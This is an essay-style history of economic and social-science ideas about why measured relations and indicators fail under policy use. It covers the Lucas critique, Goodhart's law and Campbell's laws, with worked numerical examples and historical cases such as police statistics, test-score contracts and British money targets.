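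### Inflation and output

Lucas's best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. In simplified form,

output = y* + b(inflation − expected inflation)

where y* is the normal level of output and b now stands for the response of output to unexpected inflation. Lucas derived an equation like this by assuming that sellers know the price in their own market but not the general price level. A seller whose price rises cannot tell at once whether customers want more of that product or whether all prices are going up. The sensible guess is a bit of both, so the seller produces somewhat more. A general rise that everyone expected would have no such effect.

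Set y* at 100 and b at 0.5, and suppose that inflation has averaged 2% for so long that people expect 2%. An economist who relates output to inflation over those years will find

output = 99 + 0.5 × inflation

The constant is y* minus half of the expected 2%. Nobody can learn this from the data, because expected inflation never varied. A government that treats the constant as fixed will conclude that 6% inflation would raise output to 102.

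| Inflation | Output if people expect 2% | Output if people expect 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| 2% | 100 | 98 |
| 3% | 100.5 | 98.5 |
| 5% | 101.5 | 99.5 |
| 6% | 102 | 100 |
| 7% | 102.5 | 100.5 |

Output does reach 102 while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, output returns to 100 and the promised gain is gone. An economist who estimates the equation again will find a constant of 97 and the same slope, and inflation that is unusually high for the new regime will still go with high output. A government that then returned to 2% inflation would have output of 98 until expectations came down.

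The slope can shift as well. In Lucas's model it is

b = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where β measures how willing sellers are to produce more when their own price rises relative to others, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If β is 1 and the two variances are equal, b is 0.5. A policy that makes the general price level more erratic and triples σ² cuts b to 0.25, because sellers learn that a higher price usually means only inflation. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable, since it reflects tastes and technology, and saw no reason for τ² to vary with policy on demand. Expected inflation and σ² both depend on policy.

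Economists had used the large models to test whether permanently higher inflation would leave unemployment unchanged in the long run, as Friedman and Edmund Phelps maintained. The models all indicated that unemployment would change. Lucas showed why such a test proves nothing. Suppose that when inflation is one point above its average in one year, people rightly expect it to be 0.6 points above average in the next. An equation for output that includes last year's inflation will then have coefficients of 0.5 on current inflation and −0.3 on last year's. Their sum implies that each extra point of permanent inflation raises output by 0.2, so that a move from 2% to 6% would raise it by 0.8, even though the true long-run effect in the economy that produced the data is zero.

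Events had begun to support this. Friedman argued in 1968 that the authorities could hold unemployment below its natural level only by letting inflation accelerate. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, points out that this was bold because the correlation between inflation and unemployment had been so strong until then. American inflation rose first, and from about 1970 unemployment rose with it. Lucas remarked that the estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation but not the shift in the curve that followed. This evidence comes from one episode in one country, and oil prices complicate the later years. Still, Friedman made his prediction in advance, whereas Hacche repaired the British money equation only after it had failed.

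### Lucas and Goodhart compared

Lucas and Goodhart both wrote about relations between variables. In Lucas's example, the statisticians measure inflation and output correctly throughout, so the critique does not support the idea that a measure becomes inaccurate when someone targets it.

Goodhart and Lucas differ over when a relation should fail. For Goodhart, using the relation for control is enough. For Lucas, the policy rule must change in a way that matters to the people whose decisions produce the relation. On Lucas's account, a central bank that has responded to the money figures in the same way for thirty years can continue to do so without disturbing the relation. A research paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), added that the change must also be large enough to be worth reacting to. People may ignore a small change in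 policy because adjusting to it is not worth the trouble, though a series of small changes can add up.

Lucas's relations also shift rather than collapse, and the shift can make a policy more powerful. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for investment increased firms' demand for equipment, assuming that firms expected each tax change to last. A credit that may disappear next year gives firms a strong reason to buy now. Using Hall and Jorgenson's figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that was on average absent for five years and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5. An official who trusted the old estimates would have underestimated the effect of such temporary credits.

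Because Lucas had a mechanism, he could also propose a remedy. Economists should estimate the preferences and technology behind people's decisions, and work out from these how people would behave under a different rule. This is possible only if people understand the new rule, so he concluded that policy makers who want to predict the public's response "must take the latter into their confidence". He thought nobody could use a model to forecast the effects of a series of unannounced decisions. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, calls Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique because it offers forecasters no remedy.

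Neither paper offers strong evidence. Lucas worked out three theoretical examples and did not test them. Goodhart described a pattern across countries but never gave figures for it.

On Hacche's account of the British case, the old interest-rate coefficient mixed two responses that economists could not separate while deposit rates followed Bank rate, and it became useless when the banks began to set those rates freely. The algebra is the same as in Lucas's example, with the banks' pricing rule in place of the government's policy rule, but expectations play no part because depositors were reacting to advertised interest rates. The Lucas critique therefore covers the failure of the broad money equation if it applies to any coefficient that mixes preferences with a rule, but Hacche's explanation is only closely related to the critique if it is specifically about expectations, as Lucas's own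 examples are.

Goodhart had seen part of the argument early. In 1970 he and Crockett warned about changing the rules of the game, and Steele quotes him as saying that relations which depended on past policy aims carried "no guarantee of their exact continuation". Much later, in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, he explicitly connected his law to the Lucas critique. He wrote that the law contains the core of the critique but is "rather more general", since it also covers authorities that alter their own conduct to show that they have met a target.

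That is a real difference, but Goodhart's summary of the critique is slightly inaccurate. He described it as the claim that people subject to control gain an incentive to meet the target. Nobody in Lucas's example is trying to meet a target. The sellers want to know whether their own product has become more valuable, and they would ignore the government's plans for output if they could learn nothing about prices from them. An argument about people who change their behaviour to hit a figure needs a different model, like the one Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) later built in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* for people who manipulate the data a prediction model uses.

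### When control succeeds

A relation can also vanish because a policy works. Economists often call this Friedman's thermostat. A good thermostat runs the furnace harder on cold days, so the indoor temperature hardly changes, and someone who compares fuel use with indoor temperature will find no connection. John Kareken and Robert Solow made the same point about monetary policy in 1963. The economist Nick Rowe has popularised the thermostat version.

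Suppose that inflation would be 2% without disturbances, and that each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. The central bank can foresee some disturbances but not others, and it moves the interest rate just enough to cancel the effect of those it foresees.

| Year | Foreseen disturbance | Unforeseen disturbance | Inflation if the bank does nothing | Interest rate, relative to normal | Inflation if the bank responds |
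|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.5 | 3.5% | +2 | 2.5% |
| 2 | +1 | −0.5 | 2.5% | +2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | −1 | +0.5 | 1.5% | −2 | 2.5% |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5% | −2 | 1.5% |

When the bank responds, inflation averages 2% in the years of high interest rates and 2% in the years of low ones. The correlation between the interest rate and inflation is zero, although the rate still affects inflation as strongly as before. If the bank had foreseen everything, inflation would have been 2% in all four years, with no variation to correlate with the interest rate. A bank that responded half as strongly would produce an even more misleading record. Inflation would be 3%, 2%, 2% and 1%, and high interest rates would appear to cause inflation.

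The foreseen disturbance also stops being a useful predictor. Its correlation with inflation is about 0.9 if the bank does nothing and zero if the bank responds fully. If the bank foresaw the disturbance by watching a monetary aggregate, an economist looking at the later data would report that a once reliable relation between money and inflation had collapsed after the bank began to use it for control. This fits Goodhart's wording, but the bank would be foolish to stop watching the aggregate.

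The blog post *Monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017) applies this argument to an American report which found that surveys and market measures of expected inflation did not help to forecast changes in inflation. The post quotes the report's explanation that the failure was "probably a side effect of monetary policy's success". An article from the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, makes the same argument and adds that the Federal Reserve had kept trend inflation near 2% since the early 1990s. The explanation is plausible in the American case because trend inflation, which the Federal Reserve was controlling, was steady. It does not fit Britain between 1971 and 1973, when broad money was far from steady.

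A missing correlation alone cannot show whether an instrument has an effect, since an instrument with no effect would also show no correlation. To find out, economists need cases in which the authorities moved the instrument for reasons unrelated to the disturbances.

Steele gives an example of a regularity that fails for a simpler reason. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, so a government that wants slower population growth might restrict ring sales. Couples would then marry without rings, or have children without marrying. The relation was useful for forecasting births but never for controlling them, because the rings didn't cause the births. The policy would fail even if nobody changed their expectations or cheated.

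### Testing the critique

In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced the term "super exogeneity" for the property that protects an equation from the Lucas critique. In an equation that explains money holdings by the interest rate, the interest rate is super exogenous if an economist can estimate the coefficients without also modelling how the authorities set the rate, and if those coefficients stay the same when the authorities start to set it differently. To test for this, the economist looks for a time when the behaviour of the interest rate clearly changed and checks whether the money equation changed with it. An equation that stayed stable while policy stayed the same has not been tested. In the worked example, inflation is not super exogenous, because the constant fell from 99 to 97 when average inflation rose from 2% to 6%.

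*Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, reports that Keynesian economists rejected the critique as a general principle and began early to investigate whether it mattered for actual models. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Their own test of super exogeneity, on British money demand, gave evidence against the critique, and they reported similar results from numerous other studies.

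Some of that silence came from a lack of testing. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003, cited the survey as showing how rare careful formal tests were. They compared small models of the American economy from 1966 to 1997. In one, inflation and output depended only on past values, the type of model Lucas had warned against. In the others, people formed rational expectations about the future, as he had recommended. The critique implies that the backward-looking model should have broken down around October 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures.

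The backward-looking model held up better than its forward-looking rivals. When Estrella and Fuhrer split the data at 1979, they could not reject the hypothesis that its coefficients had stayed the same (p = 0.35), but they could easily reject it for the better-fitting of the forward-looking models (p = 0.0015). However, when they searched for the most likely date of a break instead of choosing one beforehand, the backward-looking model failed as well, with a break in 1983 (p = 0.02). The forward-looking models also fitted the data so badly that their instability may reflect problems with those particular models more than with the remedy in general. Estrella and Fuhrer did not think economists should give up on the remedy, but they wanted every model tested for stability, whatever theory it came from.

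In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002, journal version 2005), Rudebusch asked why the Lucas critique was so hard to see in the data if it was correct. He simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction, because people had rational expectations and the central bank changed its rule halfway through. He based the rules on estimates of how the Federal Reserve's behavior had actually changed. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data, with 120 quarters under each rule, and tested for a break. Such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In the economies with forward-looking people, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%. Even when he roughly doubled the sensitivity of output to interest rates, the detection rate stayed below 50%.

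So an economist could easily find no break in real data even if Lucas was right. Rudebusch attributed this partly to the weakness of the test and partly to the coefficients, which moved little from one policy rule to another. He concluded that backward-looking equations are fairly insensitive even to significant changes in the policy rule, such as those the Federal Reserve had made. He warned, however, that the equations might not be suitable for studying changes outside historical experience.

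Rudebusch's simulations have two limits. First, he left out shifts in the constants, though he acknowledged that a lower inflation target would produce an "obvious Lucas critique effect" in them. The fall from 99 to 97 in the worked example above is such a shift. Second, his method needed a stable economy, so he adjusted the estimated rules for the 1960s and 1970s, under which the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than inflation had risen. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, kept this weak response, which allows inflation to rise just because people expect it to. In their simulations, the change to a stronger rule did cause breaks, both in the coefficients and in the size of the errors.

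Rudebusch mentions another contrary result from Jesper Lindé, who had found significant shifts in equations for consumption and money demand, also using simulated data. Rudebusch discounted this partly because researchers were no longer much interested in such simple equations. But they matter for assessing Goodhart's sentence, which came from a money-demand equation.

### When old data can still guide a new policy

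McKay and Wolf (2023) proved in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that, under certain conditions, economists can draw conclusions about a new rule without a complete and correct model of people's decisions, even though estimated coefficients may shift.

McKay and Wolf's method predicts the effects of a new policy rule from policy shocks, which are surprise departures from the central bank's usual rule. An older approach took one kind of shock and imagined a new surprise every quarter, each chosen to keep the interest rate where the new rule would put it. Lucas's objection applies directly to this approach, because people who understood the new rule would not be surprised every quarter. McKay and Wolf instead combine several kinds of shock on a single date, including news about interest rates in later quarters. If the combination gives people the same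 expected path of interest rates as the new rule would, they will behave as they would under that rule, and researchers can add up the measured effects of the shocks to predict the result.

The proof assumes that the policy rule affects people's decisions only through the path of interest rates they expect, and that the economy responds in proportion, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect. It also requires many different shocks, and researchers have measured few. Using two well-known series of American shocks, McKay and Wolf could still closely approximate several alternative rules, but not one that holds the interest rate fixed.

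McKay and Wolf's assumption about expected interest rates fails in models where people use policy to infer something they cannot observe. They cite Lucas's 1972 model as an example. Lucas's sellers, who guess at the general price level from their own prices, face the same kind of problem. McKay and Wolf warn that the method is less suited to a change in the inflation target than to a change in how the central bank responds to booms and recessions. Analyzing a move from 2% to 6% inflation would still require a model of how people form their expectations.

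## 1969 to 1979: Campbell's two laws and the cases behind them

Nearly everyone in the cases Donald Campbell collected was trying to reach an official figure, unlike the people in Lucas's example or the British companies whose deposits disrupted the Bank of England's equations. The police officers, teachers, factory managers and soldiers in Campbell's cases knew which number their superiors would look at, and many of them could change it.

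### An advocate of measurement

Campbell, a psychologist at Northwestern University, wanted governments to measure much more than they did. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) he urged the United States to try out new social programmes, find out whether they worked, and drop the ones that didn't. When a programme had more applicants than places, he wanted a lottery to decide who got in, so that the losers could serve as a comparison group. If a lottery was impossible, he recommended using the next best design and checking carefully for other explanations of the results.

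Campbell showed what he meant with traffic deaths in Connecticut. The governor, Abraham Ribicoff, cracked down on speeding after a record 324 deaths in 1955. The next year's total was 284, and Ribicoff credited the policy with saving 40 lives. Campbell objected that a record year was likely to be followed by a better one anyway, because an extreme year is partly bad luck. But he and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross compared Connecticut with four similar states and concluded that the crackdown had had some effect. Campbell saw no reason to suspect the death count itself, although the governor was using it to defend an unpopular policy.

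Campbell took the idea further in *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (1991), a paper he had written in 1971 and circulated for years. It describes a society that tests its reforms, publishes the data and lets critics reanalyse the data. He was not sure he wanted to live in such a society, and he told his fellow specialists to keep asking whether they should advocate "this monster of measurement and experimentation".

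### Dates and priority

The two laws come from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell's long survey of what goes wrong when social scientists evaluate government programmes. He gave a version of it as a talk in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Dartmouth College issued the text as an occasional paper in December 1976, and the journal *Evaluation and Program Planning* later published a version under the same title (Campbell 1979). He evidently revised the text after the talk, because the 1976 paper cites work from a seminar held in September 1974.

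Goodhart spoke in Sydney in July 1975, so whether he or Campbell came first seems to depend on which of Campbell's dates one uses. Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell has priority because his formulations go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant grant in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Manheim also puts Campbell first in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), although the works he cites are from 1979 for Campbell and 1975 for Goodhart.

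The 1969 article supports Rodamar. In it, Campbell warned of "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once governments used administrative records as public indicators. Two pages later he wrote that this approach would tend to make "the indicators themselves the goal of social action", and that legislators would be tempted to change the indicator instead of the problem. The article outlines both laws, though Campbell had not yet called them laws or said that the problem worsens as indicators are used more.

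Campbell was not the first to notice the problem either. He cited a 1967 article by Amitai Etzioni and Edward Lehman for the point about record keeping, and in 1976 he also cited a 1956 essay on performance measures by V. F. Ridgway. Whether he preceded Goodhart matters less, because Goodhart's sentence is about a relation between variables, while Campbell wrote about a figure and the people whose work it describes.

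### What the laws claim

According to Campbell's 1976 paper, the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Greater use also makes the indicator more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers usually combine these claims as Campbell's law, but Campbell called them two laws, and either can hold without the other. A police force that leaves complaints out of its records has a false crime rate, though its officers may patrol exactly as before. If the force instead keeps accurate records but drops difficult investigations to clear up easy thefts, its policing gets worse even though the crime count is correct.

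Read strictly, the law about corruption concerns the pressure to corrupt an indicator. An indicator under heavy pressure can stay accurate if other people guard it well enough. Campbell's examples show that he expected the pressure to succeed fairly often, but he did not write that it always would.

Both laws are also comparative. They contain no threshold beyond which an indicator stops being useful, and Campbell's training would have made him wary of one. Earlier in the same paper he praised psychologists for recognising "degrees of validity lying between total worthlessness and utter perfection", and for their willingness to use measures they knew to be biased. An indicator that has lost some accuracy may still be the best one available. A fair test of the laws would compare indicators that governments use to different degrees, or follow one indicator as its use increases, while holding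 rewards and safeguards roughly constant.

The word "any" makes the laws broad, but they apply only to social indicators used in social decisions. Campbell also limited them with the phrase "at least for the U.S. scene", probably because he was addressing an audience in a communist country about mostly American experience. He had told his listeners to judge for themselves how far the same political problems would arise in their own systems. A few paragraphs later he wrote that Soviet studies of industry demonstrated that the problem "may be a universal one", which claims only a possibility despite the strong verb. He took his evidence seriously but described it as a whole as "predominantly anecdotal".

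### Votes and the census

Campbell began by comparing vote counts with the census in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions to protect elections but few to protect the census, and those few would have been easy to evade. Yet people in the region trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had tried hard to corrupt the counts. Until recently, he wrote, politicians had not used the census to make decisions, and for decades they had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census.

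Campbell's comparison of voting and census figures bears only on corruption of the indicator. It is the one case in which he set a heavily used indicator beside a little used one, so it comes closest to a test of the law. But he compared their reputations and gave no estimate of how many votes were false. The only census error he mentioned was an undercount of young black men, which shows that a figure can be wrong without anyone trying to corrupt it. Rival parties also have a strong incentive to find and publicise election fraud, so the difference in reputation may partly reflect closer scrutiny of elections.

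In 1971 Campbell had been more hopeful about voting. He described how election officials had responded to abuses over time by adding registration lists, signed records of who had voted, poll watchers from competing parties, and recounts. He thought these procedures were "probably adequate, if vigorously implemented". He blamed dishonest elections on neglect, such as leaving dead people on the register or letting a single political machine supply all the poll watchers. If he was right, the importance of votes gives people a reason to cheat, and lax enforcement lets them succeed.

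### Police figures

Campbell's next example was the clearance rate, the proportion of recorded crimes that the police solve. Administrators and the public put pressure on some American police departments when the rate was low. Campbell's source was *Justice Without Trial* (1966), by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick.

Suppose victims report 1,000 burglaries and the police solve 200, a rate of 20%. Officers can raise the rate to 25% by not recording 200 of the unsolved complaints, or by delaying the paperwork until they solve them. Campbell noted that this is hard to detect because nobody else keeps a record of the complaints. The police can also reach 25% by persuading a captured burglar to confess to 50 more burglaries. According to Skolnick, they offered burglars lighter sentences for admitting to more crimes. He believed that many of these confessions were false.

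Missing complaints corrupt the indicator. The confessions do too, and they also distort the administration of justice, because the people who claim to have done the most harm get lighter sentences. Campbell called Skolnick's findings illustrations, and he gave no figures for how often any of this happened or for what police did in departments that ignored the clearance rate. He thought plea bargaining was probably harmless in most cases, but that it caused trouble when the police had a use for the confessions.

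He also wrote that the main effect of President Nixon's campaign against crime had been to corrupt the crime figures, because police left crimes unrecorded or moved them into less serious categories. For example, if a department counts thefts of $50 or more separately, an officer who values a stolen bicycle at $45 instead of $55 lowers the count of serious thefts by one. Campbell thought this corruption was well documented. He cited two magazine articles, one of which reported downgrading in Baltimore, and a conference paper that became *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974), by Seidman and Couzens. In that article, Seidman and Couzens discuss how police under pressure manipulated the statistics they supplied to the national Uniform Crime Reports. Seidman and Couzens relate this to the politics of the 1960s, when "crime in the streets" became a major issue and changes in the crime rate began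 to matter to politicians.

This evidence supports the law about corruption, but it does not show that corrupted figures were the campaign's main effect. That would also require knowing what happened to crime itself, and Campbell mentioned no crime count independent of the police.

His 1969 article includes a police example, left out of the 1976 list, that shows how one reform affected two measures differently. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, he also reformed its record keeping, and recorded thefts under $50 jumped. Campbell inferred that the old records had omitted many complaints. Recorded homicides barely changed. "Not all measures are equally susceptible," he wrote. Politicians and newspapers probably care at least as much about murder as about petty theft, so the difference cannot be due only to how much people used the two figures. A killing is also harder to leave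 out of the records than a petty theft. But Campbell observed in 1971 that bias can still enter when officials classify a death, for instance as murder, suicide or natural causes.

Wilson could not have kept the old system just to keep the figures comparable. Campbell thought that if he had, patrolmen who resented the reforms would have deliberately started recording the missing complaints, so that crime appeared to surge under their new chief. People may corrupt an indicator to discredit their superiors as well as to make themselves look good.

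### Placements and test scores

Campbell drew on the sociologist Peter Blau's book *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* for evidence of how productivity standards affected staff in government offices. In an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, interviews became quick and ineffective. When the rating depended on the number of people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell noted that people called this practice "creaming".

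Both ratings distorted the work, though the counts could be accurate. If an easy placement takes an hour and a difficult one takes five, a worker with ten hours can place ten people or two. A worker who chooses the easy placements can truthfully report ten, but some of those people would have found jobs without help, so the number of placements becomes a poorer guide to how much good the office does.

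Campbell's clearest case came from Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas. Private contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction to help children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores improved. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific questions that would be on the final test. Campbell's source was a 1971 article by Robert Stake on the hazards of testing under such contracts.

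A test works because its questions are a sample. If a test uses 50 words taken at random from a list of 5,000, a child who knows 40% of the list should get about 20 right. If a contractor teaches 15 of the words the child would have missed, the score rises to 35, or 70%, while the child's knowledge of the whole list rises from 40% to 40.3%. Both laws apply, because the score no longer indicates vocabulary and the lessons have gone into 15 arbitrary words. The causal evidence is better than in most of the other cases, since the contractors taught the questions that determined their pay.

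The contractors argued in their defense that the agreement defined the goal as higher scores on that test, and that they had raised the scores. Most people considered this scandalous. Campbell wrote that people were still debating whether teachers could use similar questions from other tests.

He also passed on what he called rumours about other programmes of this kind. Some staff supposedly gave the initial test in a way that kept scores low, and others supposedly enrolled only the children with the lowest initial scores. A child who usually scores 50 but gets 40 on a bad day will probably return to about 50 on the next test, so the programme can report a gain of ten points without teaching anything. Campbell had warned about the same effect in the Connecticut traffic figures.

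Campbell's remarks on testing are among the most quoted parts of the paper, but people often leave out the beginning. He first wrote that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators of general school achievement "under conditions of normal ...". He objected to making the scores the goal of teaching, because the tests then lose their value as indicators and distort education.

### Factories and battalions

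Campbell's Soviet evidence came from two American books, by David Granick (1954) and Joseph Berliner (1957), which he cited as reviews of a large literature. He wrote that the value, weight and number of a factory's products had all been useful summaries of its output before planners set quantitative goals, but that each caused problems once it became the official goal. Factories that had to maximise value made a single product, to avoid stopping production while they retooled. Factories with a weight goal favoured the heaviest items, such as the largest nails, and those with a number goal favoured the smallest. The result was a surplus of unneeded goods and a shortage of needed ones.

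This supports the law about distortion. The tonnage and the nails were presumably real. The evidence also comes from outside the United States, which is why Campbell thought the problem might be universal. But evidence from a second political system hardly establishes that, particularly since planners there could judge a whole factory by one number, whether or not anyone wanted its products. Campbell did not name a nail factory, and he reported no output figures from before and after the goals were introduced. His more useful observation is that the distortion changed with the goal. The same industry could err towards heavy or light products depending on what the planners counted, which is hard to explain without the goal.

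His last example was the body count in Vietnam. Early in the war, American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and too large to believe. American officials tried to correct this with a deliberately conservative figure that counted only the bodies the enemy had left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to judge battalions and other units as well as to follow the war. Having bodies to count became a goal for these units, alongside or in place of older goals such as controlling territory. Senior officers passed this pressure down the ranks. Because guerrillas could be men or women of many ages, it was often unclear whom a soldier could count as an enemy.

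Campbell saw both laws at work here. He even attributed Lieutenant William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre of 1968 to the need for bodies to put in a weekly report. He cited no source for this claim or for anything else in the Vietnam example. The body count may have encouraged indiscriminate killing, but a single sentence about one officer's motives cannot establish that. Officials introduced the body count to replace a worse number, and it apparently caused harm once they used it to rate the people who did the counting.

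### What the cases can support

Campbell chose these examples to illustrate laws he had already stated. That was reasonable in a talk, but the examples cannot show how often indicators go wrong, because he did not start from a list of heavily used indicators and count how many failed.

Few of the cases include any comparison, and none follows an indicator as its use increases. The claim that more use brings more corruption therefore has less support than the claim that corruption occurs. At best, the cases show what happened after someone attached a rating or a payment to a figure, not whether a slightly smaller payment would have done slightly less damage.

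In several of the cases, rewards were strong and checks were weak. The contractors' pay depended on test scores. Superiors judged the police by complaints that only the police recorded. Soldiers reported their own successes. It is therefore difficult to separate the effect of using an indicator in decisions, the only one Campbell's wording mentions, from the effect of letting people with a stake in the indicator produce it.

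Campbell named indicators that did not fit this pattern. At the start of the passage on the laws, he gave the unemployment and cost-of-living indices as examples of statistics that already had a recognised place in political decisions. A few pages later he described the cost-of-living index and the census as "relatively immune to distortion". If use in decisions were enough to distort an indicator, the cost-of-living index should have been badly distorted. In 1969 he had called such figures grounds for optimism, because the government published price and unemployment statistics that embarrassed it and conducted censuses that led to states losing seats in Congress.

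The census appears on both sides of Campbell's argument. In his Chicago example, people could trust it because nobody had used it for political decisions, but it also determines the allocation of seats in Congress, which is a political decision with large consequences. He might have replied that the local politicians who would have liked to change the numbers did not control the count. This defence is plausible, but it makes control over the record as important as the use of the figure. A law that included control would predict trouble with clearance rates and much less trouble with consumer prices, which fits his examples better than the law he wrote.

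The 1969 article also describes an indicator that lost some of its meaning without corruption or rewards. Germany changed its divorce law in 1900, and the divorce rate shifted significantly. Campbell thought it unlikely that marriages had become more harmonious or stable. The new law had made the divorce rate a less valid indicator of marital discord. Similarly, a change in the rules altered what economists could infer from an accurate count of British money after 1971.

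### Campbell's remedies

Campbell called the corruption of indicators one of the main problems for evaluators to solve, and he expected it to get worse as quantitative evaluation spread. He proposed that researchers study how such abuses come to light and build the safeguards that expose them into other programmes. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had discovered what the contractors were doing, and in a later experiment of the same kind, the Seattle teachers' union acted as a watchdog. Campbell also wanted researchers to find out what protected the census and the cost-of-living index from corruption.

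Campbell recommended that evaluators judge policies and refuse to judge individual administrators, teachers or clients, which would have ruled out several of his own examples. His reasons were partly moral and partly, he admitted, cowardly, since people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the measurements. Under this rule, a police chief could still learn from clearance rates but could not use them to decide which captain to promote. But voters and managers often want to know which captain is doing badly.

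He also favoured using several indicators at once, with everyone recognising that all of them were imperfect. In 1969 he had suggested that the political opposition add its own indicators, and that both parties be able to audit the records. The statistical argument for using several measures is that if their faults are unrelated, they are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. This argument is weaker when the people being evaluated can influence all the measures, because they can then push them the same way.

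Campbell noted in half a sentence that Ridgway doubted this remedy, but he did not answer the doubt. Ridgway's 1956 essay, as the accounting scholar James R. Martin summarises it, accepted that quantitative measures were useful but reported harmful consequences from single measures, sets of measures and weighted combinations. With several separate measures, a worker has to guess whether a gain on one will outweigh the resulting loss on another. A combined score removes the guesswork by attaching explicit weights, but the weights can mislead too. If an employment office awards two points for a placement that takes four hours and one point for an interview that takes one hour, staff will earn twice as many points per hour by interviewing people and never finding them work.

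Several of his other proposals rely on independent evidence instead of more numbers from the same source. In 1971 he suggested giving large evaluations to two contractors, each doing half the work and choosing its own methods. He guessed this would add 25% to 50% to the cost, and thought agreement between the two would be worth the money. He wanted outsiders to have access to the data, and junior researchers to have the right to publish dissenting reports. In 1976 he added that evaluators should collect the opinions of staff, clients and local observers. If these contradicted the statistics, evaluators should distrust the statistics until they understood why. He compared this to a laboratory, where scientists usually discover a faulty meter because they have some idea what it should show.

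He expected opinion surveys to need similar protection. If a government used residents' answers to decide which services to fund, local organisations might campaign for particular answers, as parties do for votes, and residents might exaggerate their complaints to attract more money. He still thought surveys would be useful if researchers developed safeguards in time, and he wanted that work to start before the problems arrived. At the end of the paper he wrote that the overall picture was "not as gloomy as this seems".

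The 1971 paper proposes a way to test part of the law about corruption. Campbell observed that records nobody expects to matter may change once the public starts to examine them, but he did not assume they would get worse. Officials might keep them more carefully, or more defensively. He proposed that researchers visit half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago and copy their records. A year later they would compare the quality of those records with the quality at the agencies they had not visited, and at offices of the same agencies in other regions. He thought police stations, coroners' offices and hospitals would suit the same experiment. In 1976 he had no such results to report, and he stated the law without allowing that scrutiny might improve the figures.

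## 1976 to the present: what happened to money relations under targets

When Goodhart spoke in Sydney in July 1975, no central bank had worked under a published money target for a full year. By the late 1970s Switzerland, Canada, Britain, France and Italy had joined West Germany and the United States in setting money targets. The next decade could provide a test of his observation that the British figures of 1971 to 1973 could not, because officials now announced how fast an aggregate should grow and often raised interest rates when it grew faster.

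A convincing test needs an aggregate that still predicts income or prices when targeting begins, officials who really try to hit the target, and a comparable aggregate that they don't target. Britain's published targets fail the first condition because the targeted aggregates had already stopped predicting either income or prices.

### A target without an equation

Britain had a money target before 1976, although it published no annual target for broad money while the equation was failing. Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*, found in the official papers that the Treasury and the Bank had agreed on a secret one in March 1972. That month's Budget aimed at real growth of 5%. The Bank's demand-for-money equations implied that broad money would have to grow by about 20% over the year if interest rates were not to rise much. Officials adopted this forecast as a target, hoping that money growth above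 the target would give them grounds for raising rates. Broad money grew by 27%.

The secret target makes 1972 a better example of Goodhart's sentence than it first appears, because officials took a number from the estimated relation and tried to set policy by it. Targeting was still not the likely cause of the breakdown, because the equation was already underpredicting in the last quarter of 1971, depositors could not react to a target they did not know about, and Heath resisted the higher interest rates that would have enforced it.

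Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor, published a figure of 12% for M3 in July 1976 and a range of 9–13% for £M3 that December, when Britain was borrowing from the IMF. His officials wanted the targets mainly to calm the financial markets and restrain public spending. Kit McMahon, a director of the Bank, wrote privately that a public target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck". The rope was an accounting identity:

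change in £M3 = government borrowing − sales of government debt to the public + bank lending + net inflows from abroad

If bank lending had to rise for the economy to recover, the government could keep £M3 within its range only by borrowing less or selling more debt. This follows from an accounting identity, which holds whether or not £M3 is connected with inflation.

Nobody at the Bank thought the relation between money and incomes was reliable. In 1977 two of its economists reported internally that they could find no simple equation for broad money. Goodhart wrote in January of that year that the relation between the aggregates and incomes had largely collapsed, and that this was "perhaps not the best time to make a big splash" about it. Because the relation had failed before any target was published, a published target cannot have caused the failure.

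The Bank's equation for M1, which had no target, still worked reasonably well in the late 1970s, so the Bank had been pressing for more attention to M1. As before, though, M1's different composition could explain the equation's success just as well as the lack of a target could.

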